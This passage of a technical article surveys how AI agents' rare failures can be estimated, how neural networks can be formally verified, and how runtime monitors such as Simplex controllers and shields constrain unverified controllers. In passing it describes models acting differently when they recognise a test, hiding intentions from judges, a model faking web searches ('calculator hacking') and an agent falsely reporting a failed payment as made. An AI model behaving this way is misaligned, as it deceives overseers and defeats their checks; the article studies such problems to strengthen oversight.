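for large $n$, with constants $c$ and $k$ that the tester estimates from the highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for $Q(10{,}000)$ is $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2 percent, and for $Q(100{,}000)$ it is about 1.7 percent. A tester who sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no misbehaviour at all.

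Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. An upper bound with 95 percent confidence should be too low at most 5 percent of the time, so these forecasts are useful but are not guarantees. No experiment extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the queries used to make a forecast always came from the same source as the queries it covered.

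The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They show that part of the error is noise, which affects every model, and part depends on whether the highest scores follow the assumed curve. The forecast can also miss a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. If common prompts give no information about how the model responds to these attacks, no forecast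 based only on common prompts can succeed.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model by training it so that forecasts from small samples would match its worst results on large ones. This reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The approach resembles asking a programmer to rewrite code that an analyser can't handle. A model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks, whereas the original model had leaked the password in 388.

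### Probabilities too small to sample

Testers can also make failures more common during the test and then correct for it. Suppose one invoice in a million is in a foreign currency, and the agent gets 30 percent of these wrong but handles all others correctly. A random sample of 10,000 invoices will probably contain no foreign ones. With *importance sampling*, the tester might make half of the test invoices foreign, which is 500,000 times their usual share, and divide the resulting failure rate by 500,000. If the agent gets 150 of 1,000 test invoices wrong, the estimate is 0.15/500,000, or 3 in 10 million, which matches the true failure rate.

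However, the tester has to know where to look. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared programs that search for such inputs with a method that doesn't need to find any. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each method to use only 65,536.

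The method without a search records the network's internal activity on each input, splits it into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton still think that methods that don't search for an input are worth developing, because a search may be hopeless. If a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

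Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirm that search methods often find nothing and return an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest events. Their own method uses *splitting*, which keeps the samples that come closest to the rare event, generates new ones near them and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If one sample in ten passes at each of five thresholds, the estimated probability is one in 100,000. This method was often more accurate, but the recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A cautious verifier would also rather overestimate than underestimate, but a method that tends to overestimate does not provide a proven upper bound.

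Splitting also works without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. But their prompts are artificial strings generated with the help of another model, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

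### When trials are not independent

A set of 10,000 test cases may contain far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. Suppose a company writes 100 invoice templates and makes 100 versions of each by changing the names and dates. If success depends only on the template, the company has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports that failures clustered in a similar way on automatically varied arithmetic problems, where a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures.

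The opposite mistake is to try each input only once, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

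Failures in use can be correlated even when the tests were independent. The 30,000 wrong payments that the rule of three allows might all happen on one day, if every copy of the agent misreads the same new tax form.

### When conditions change

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so a figure measured at one site may not hold at another. A verifier can allow for limited change in the inputs. If no kind of input becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of $k$. With 10,000 trials without a failure and $k = 5$, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15 percent.

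No such $k$ exists if people can choose the inputs. Suppose the agent always pays too much when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and one ordinary invoice in 100,000 contains it. A test on 10,000 invoices has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, but a dishonest supplier who discovers the phrase can put it in every invoice.

OpenAI tries to match real conditions by replaying old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations with an earlier model, let the new model write the next response and count various kinds of misbehaviour. For three models in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories, but among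 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, they were more accurate in 8 of 11.

The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. And if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean record may be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

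### When the judge is weaker than the system

The rule of three assumes that the verifier notices every failure. If a judge notices only a share $s$ of them, $n$ trials without a reported failure give the bound

$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

A judge who catches half of all failures therefore needs twice as many trials. The company can estimate $s$ by planting known failures among the test cases, but a capable agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than any that people think to plant.

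False alarms matter too when failures are rare. If the agent fails once in 100,000 payments and the judge wrongly objects to one correct payment in 1,000, the judge raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure. The company can recheck the flagged payments by hand, but that won't find the failures the judge missed. Checking an answer also often takes much longer than producing it, as Butler and Finelli note.

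Williams and colleagues use language models as judges and say that detecting deception often depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, which would lower $s$ without anyone noticing.

How much this matters depends on the property. The company can check whether an agent has overspent by adding up the payments on a bank statement, so $s$ is close to 1 however clever the agent is. For a well-hidden flaw in the agent's code, a less skilled reviewer's $s$ could be close to 0, and then even a million clean reviews would provide almost no evidence.

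## Can properties of a trained neural network be proved?

A company that only tests its agent treats the neural network inside as a black box, but anyone with the model's files can read every number in it. The rule for computing each layer from the previous one is also simple. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed *weights* and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called *ReLU*. But the files contain no explanation of what the numbers are for. Engineers can explain the variables in a flight-control program, but nobody chose any of the network's weights for a reason; a training process adjusted them until the outputs were good.

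Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three neurons and one output. Write $r(z)$ for ReLU, so that $r(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The first network computes

$$r(x_1 - x_2) + r(x_2) - r(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, and the first adds whatever $x_1$ exceeds it by, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. The second network computes

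$$0.24\,r(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,r(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,r(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07.$$

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.05, 9.03 and 92.79, so it seems to pick the larger number too, with a small error. But for (100, 0) it returns 107.9.

A verifier can find the worst error without knowing what the weights mean. Each neuron is either "on", passing its total along, or "off", returning 0. If both inputs are between 0 and 100, only three of the eight combinations of on and off can occur, and in each the output is a linear function of the inputs. Checking the corners of the corresponding three regions of inputs proves that the output is never more than 7.9 above the larger input or more than 0.69 below it.

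### Bounds that widen from layer to layer

A large network has far too many combinations to check, so verifiers usually begin by passing intervals through the layers. Take a network with two neurons whose inputs are both between −1 and 1:

$$y_1 = r(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y_2 = r(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = y_1 + y_2.$$

Both totals are between −2 and 2, so each neuron returns a value between 0 and 2, and the output is between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is sound, but it is twice the true maximum of 2. Both neurons could return 2 only if $x_2$ were 1 and −1 at the same time.

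The error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same weights but no ReLU. Two such layers double each input, so the true range is −2 to 2, but the computed interval is −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the interval. After 20 layers, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

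A tighter method called CROWN keeps a linear formula in the original inputs instead of a pair of numbers. If a neuron's total $z$ is between −2 and 2, then $r(z) \le z/2 + 1$. Adding this bound for both neurons gives

$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which can't happen with intervals. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of CROWN's intermediate steps to save memory, the bounds for a four-layer network shifted by less than 6, but the bounds for a six-layer network shifted by more than 700.

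### Splitting into cases

If a bound of 3 is too loose for the property, the verifier can split the problem according to which neurons are on:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Largest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The bound is now exact. But every undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give more than $10^{15}$ cases. Modern verifiers therefore use *branch and bound*. They split one neuron at a time, recompute the bounds, and drop every case that already satisfies the property. To prove that the output stays below 3.5, for example, they would not have to split any neurons.

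No known method avoids the exponential growth in every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle requires "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $r(c - a - b)$ returns 1 if this requirement fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each requirement, the outputs add up to the number of failed requirements. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes this sum 0. A few more neurons rule out fractional inputs. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

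Transformers can be harder still. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified kind in which each attention head attends to exactly one earlier position instead of a weighted mixture. Deciding whether two of these transformers give the same output on every input is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it takes memory that grows exponentially with their size. It has been proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no efficient solution, while most computer scientists believe the same of NP-complete problems but no one has proved it.

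The proof relies on transformers that act as enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't do this and may be easier to verify. As with the halting problem, a worst-case result does not show that a particular transformer is hard to verify.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of the networks:

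| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A Lyapunov function falls in a given region |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys fixed rules for given flight situations |
| Image-classifying transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
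| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for the sentence filter to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16. Other problems were to determine whether a network's output always rises when a certain input rises, or whether its plan for a power grid comes close enough to staying within the grid's physical limits.

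A network with many parameters can be easier to verify than its size suggests. If only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most neurons can't switch between on and off. Another network in the competition has 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

Robustness is harder to prove when the whole image can change, even for networks trained to be easier to verify. One such classifier labels 84 percent of small test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 percent that the label was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. A similar classifier, built for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent could be proved both correct and robust to changes of that size.

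The sentence filter is the closest of these problems to what a language model does. It detects, for instance, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. A larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verified filter takes only 30 of those numbers as input. The proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for a set of known rewordings, but not the larger model or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

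Verifiers can be wrong. In the competition, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their calculations. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require a checkable proof for every property a tool claims to have proved.

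The most capable AI models are far larger. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 13 million times as large as the image-classifying transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the methods weaken quickly even on GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The paper tries to prove that findings about GPT-2's attention heads still hold when the heads' inputs change slightly. In the second layer, with changes of at most 0.001, CROWN could prove 0.2 percent of the findings and the paper's own method 47.9 percent.

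Small numerical changes are also an odd way to vary text, since there is no continuous range of words between "pay" and "refuse". A verifier could instead try to cover all texts up to a certain length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a method for translating a language model into a simpler kind of machine, but it needs a table whose size is the vocabulary size raised to the power of twice the text length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and texts of ten fragments, the table would have about $10^{94}$ entries. The method has not been tried on a real model.

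### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation does not use any knowledge of how the network solves its task. Someone with that knowledge might be able to write a much shorter proof. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to gain it by working out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head. Each transformer received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right 99.92 percent of the time. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so the simplest way to prove a transformer's accuracy is to try them all.

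To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out the network's algorithm. The attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, while its position in the sequence has little effect.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. Wherever a strategy had no explanation for part of the network, it assumed that this part did whatever would harm accuracy most. Here are four of the strategies:

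| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The third strategy avoids checking the smaller numbers one by one, because the network should give them little attention whatever they are.

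Intervals become too wide when two terms depend on the same number but are bounded separately. The trick in the table deals with the same problem. Before taking minimums, Gross and colleagues moved the part of the second term that depended on the shared number into the first term, so that opposite effects could cancel. They knew where this would help because they had seen which quantities varied together.

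Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free numbers that a proof leaves unexplained. The count was about a billion for the brute-force proof, 16,000 for the second strategy and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. Short proofs that made little use of the explanation gave poor bounds, and some guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be better for networks that followed the supposed algorithm more closely. These results come from one toy task, but they suggest a demanding test for any explanation of a network, which is whether someone can use it to shorten a proof.

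*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine permutations. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how a layer of neurons helps a network add numbers as on a clock face, which earlier explanations had left unexplained.

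### Small errors that add up

Even the best explanation in these experiments was incomplete. In the transformers that pick the largest number, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention and is about 600 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole attention calculation with its main pattern and introduce little error. But that calculation is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

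If 10,000 errors each have size 1 and a random sign, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 100. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10,000. The verifier can use the smaller figure only if it can prove that the errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound for the error $\varepsilon_l$ of an explanation after layer $l$:

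$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $\delta_l$ is the error that layer $l$ introduces, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify error from earlier layers. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can double the error it receives, the bound is about 41 after 12 layers and about $10^{28}$ after 100.

That paper also addresses another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. It shows how to produce a proof about a network from any *crosscoder*, a program that learns to describe the activity in many of the network's layers with one shared list of features. The resulting bounds are still worthless for whole models, but not for single layers.

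Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this overlap, using a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, the new crosscoders retained about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for ordinary ones.

Other researchers try to explain only one behaviour at a time. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. They use network verifiers to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network over a whole region of inputs, which earlier methods could not guarantee.

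### Heuristic arguments

If worst-case reasoning about noise is hopeless, a verifier could instead assume that unexplained errors are independent until someone gives a reason why they aren't. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*.

If both inputs to the two-neuron network are chosen at random between −1 and 1, each neuron returns more than 1 with probability 1/8. If we presume the neurons are independent, we estimate that both do so with probability 1/64. But the neurons depend on $x_2$ in opposite ways and their sum can't exceed 2, so they can't both return more than 1. Including this information lowers the estimate to 0, which is correct. New information can change a heuristic argument in this way, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

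The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a success with this approach. Its algorithm starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and tracks how the distribution changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated the average output as accurately as random sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes gave useful estimates of probabilities too small for sampling to detect.

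But those networks had random weights. Training creates the kind of dependence that the algorithm ignores, and the centre has yet to extend the result to trained networks in general, though *Competing with sampling* reports that it has made some progress on those with two layers. The centre's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models that have fewer than 1,500 parameters and still lack a full explanation.

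### The no-coincidence conjecture

This programme makes sense only if a network's surprising abilities have reasons that someone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 3s made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's proposal into a precise conjecture about circuits.

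Consider a circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and is *reversible*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. It has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so the probability of $P$ would be about

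$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this is around $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient program $V$ that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation of reasonable length, such that:

- for every circuit with property $P$, there is an explanation that $V$ accepts;
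- for 99 percent of random circuits, there is none.

"Efficient" and "reasonable" mean that the running time and the length grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.

$V$ would be complete but not sound. A circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37 percent chance of having property $P$. $V$ must accept every such circuit that has the property but cannot distinguish them from the others, so it will presumably accept many that don't have it. An accepted explanation therefore makes the property plausible but does not guarantee it. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

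The evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from experience. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the centre's executive director, argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computational experiment, from biased billiard balls to patterns in the primes. Neural networks are the main exception so far, which the essay attributes to their size rather than to a difference in kind.

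Two earlier versions of the conjecture turned out to be unconvincing, one of them because a program could pass by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The Alignment Research Center says a cleverer form of sampling might make the present version trivial too. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. Jacob Hilton, who leads its research, says the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny share of random circuits had the property.

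*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose stating the conjecture for neural networks instead of circuits. They show which wide random networks have nearly independent outputs, so that a striking pattern in those outputs would count as a coincidence that needs explaining.

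Even if every surprising ability has an explanation, finding it may be impractical. *Returning to ARC* treats this as a separate and greater risk, and gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. The essay gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

### Honesty is not a property of inputs and outputs

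Even if these methods worked on networks of any size, the verifier would still need a property to prove. Every property in the competition is a condition on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Robustness fits this form because it only requires the label to stay the same, whether or not it is right.

Deception can't be specified as a condition on inputs and outputs, because a mistake and a lie can have the same input and output. For example, after a payment fails, one agent might report that it went through because it misread the bank's reply, and another because it wants to hide the failure.

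The company could settle for a weaker guarantee, that the agent never reports a payment as made unless the bank's records confirm it. This condition concerns inputs and outputs, but it requires a definition that covers every text that amounts to such a report, including hints and half-truths.

A definition that separates lies from mistakes would have to refer to what happens inside the network, such as whether it represents the payment as failed while writing that it succeeded. The verifier would first have to establish which internal activity represents "the payment failed" and show that this activity means the same thing on inputs nobody has examined, so it would rely on an explanation of the network to state the property as well as to prove it.

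The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid having to define deception by using an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate during training. A verifier could use this explanation to predict when the reason for the accuracy would stop applying, for example because the model answers truthfully only when it classifies its input as part of training. The explanation of the network would have to be complete enough to include such a condition, even if the condition had never affected an answer during training.

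## Can a small trusted component enforce the property from outside?

If every payment an AI agent makes has to pass through a small program that the agent can't change, the verifier only has to prove that this program blocks overspending. The company doesn't need a proof that the agent's network will never try to overspend, and nobody can yet produce one. The board program that rejects illegal chess moves works the same way.

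*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program, bubble sort, correct but can't verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort can take 500 billion. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is replaced by a person moving items by hand.

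### Switching while recovery is still possible

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is correct. In 2001 Sha proposed checking instead whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command. This design, the *Simplex architecture*, has an unverified advanced controller, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

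The decision module has to act before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore look for a *recovery region*, which *Certified Control* (2021) defines as the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The decision module uses the boundary of this region to determine when to switch to the simple controller.

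For a braking car, we can calculate the boundary by hand. Suppose the car must stop before a line $d$ metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by $b = 8$ m/s², the advanced controller can accelerate by at most $a = 2$ m/s², and the decision module checks the car every $T = 0.5$ seconds. At speed $v$, full braking takes $v^2/2b$ metres, so the car is in the recovery region if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

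At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25 metres. But the decision module can't wait until only 25 metres are left, because the car might accelerate until the next check. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, allow for this by leaving the advanced controller in charge only if

$$d \ge vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

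The first two terms are the distance the car covers in half a second at full acceleration, here 10.25 metres. The last term is the braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s, about 27.6 metres. If less than 37.8 metres is left, the decision module brakes as hard as it can.

The recovery region is an inductive invariant. If the test passes, the car will still be able to stop in time at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does. If the test fails, the car brakes fully, and $d$ and $v^2/2b$ both shrink at rate $v$, so $d$ stays at least as large as $v^2/2b$. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their proof allows the advanced controller to request any acceleration within its limits, so engineers can replace that controller with a neural network without changing the proof.

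The rule is cautious because it assumes full acceleration even if the advanced controller requests braking. Selvaraj and colleagues also proved a version that uses the requested acceleration. If the controller requests a constant speed, 35 metres are enough. But just putting the request into the formula is unsafe. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, 10 centimetres from the line, and the controller requests braking at 4 m/s². The formula treats the car as stopping, rolling backwards and returning to where it started after half a second, so it gives a required distance of only 6.25 centimetres. A real car doesn't roll backwards when it brakes, and it would stop after 12.5 centimetres, 2.5 centimetres past the line. The correct version treats this case separately. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the faulty formula can be proved safe in a model that checks safety only at the end of each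 interval.

A badly chosen invariant can hide mistakes too. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows that the invariant "the car has not passed the line" is so weak that a faulty braking controller can pass verification. A stronger invariant prevents this by requiring $v^2$ to be at most $2b$ times the remaining distance, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is its braking deceleration.

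### What the backup needs

The guarantee holds only if the decision module and the simple controller work in every cycle. An operating system crash can stop both, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple components, that these components always run on time, and that they survive every fault the design is meant to handle.

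Even the backup controller can go unverified if the system checks that controller's plans while running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that such a design is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 fighters from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. If a check takes too long, such designs use a stored plan that has already passed, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

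The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an F-16 student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain.

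Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do that. A system can therefore lose its guarantee because of false alarms, even if each one errs on the safe side.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

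A decision module that slams on the brakes is hard on passengers and machinery. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It measures the margin of safety, $h$, which for the car is $d - v^2/2b$. A filter permits only those commands for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it must shrink, so it never becomes negative. Of the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the command the advanced controller requested. It is the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

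If the car accelerates at rate $u$, the margin changes at rate $-v - vu/b$, and the condition becomes $u \le b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. For a speed of 20 m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, this gives:

| Distance to the line | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

At 35 metres, the filter changes a request to hold the speed into moderate braking, but it passes a request to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged. To brake this gently, it has to start intervening at 50 metres, whereas the Simplex rule doesn't intervene until 37.8 metres. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter wouldn't intervene until 37.5 metres and would then brake more sharply.

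These figures assume that the filter acts continuously. A filter that acts at intervals needs an extra margin, which engineers often calculate from the length of the interval and how fast the state can change, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. For complicated systems, finding a suitable $h$ is about as hard as finding a barrier certificate.

In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call such a filter a *shield*. It lets the program experiment without making dangerous errors. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step and must never run flat away from its charger. The shield's designer works backwards from failure. A robot two steps away with one unit left can't get back, so a robot three steps away with two units left can't either. Continuing this way shows that the robot is safe exactly when its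 charge is at least its distance from the charger. The shield allows any move that keeps the robot safe and blocks the rest. If the robot is four steps away with five units left, the shield blocks a step further out, which would leave it five steps away with four units.

A shield can also work with quantities that aren't known exactly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) considers a vehicle whose braking is weaker in some places than in others, for example because of a slope. The loss of braking is unknown, but it changes by at most $k$ per metre. The shield keeps an upper estimate of the loss and raises it by $k$ for every metre travelled, so the estimate is never too low. A new measurement can lower the estimate, which allows the vehicle to drive faster.

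### Gates in software

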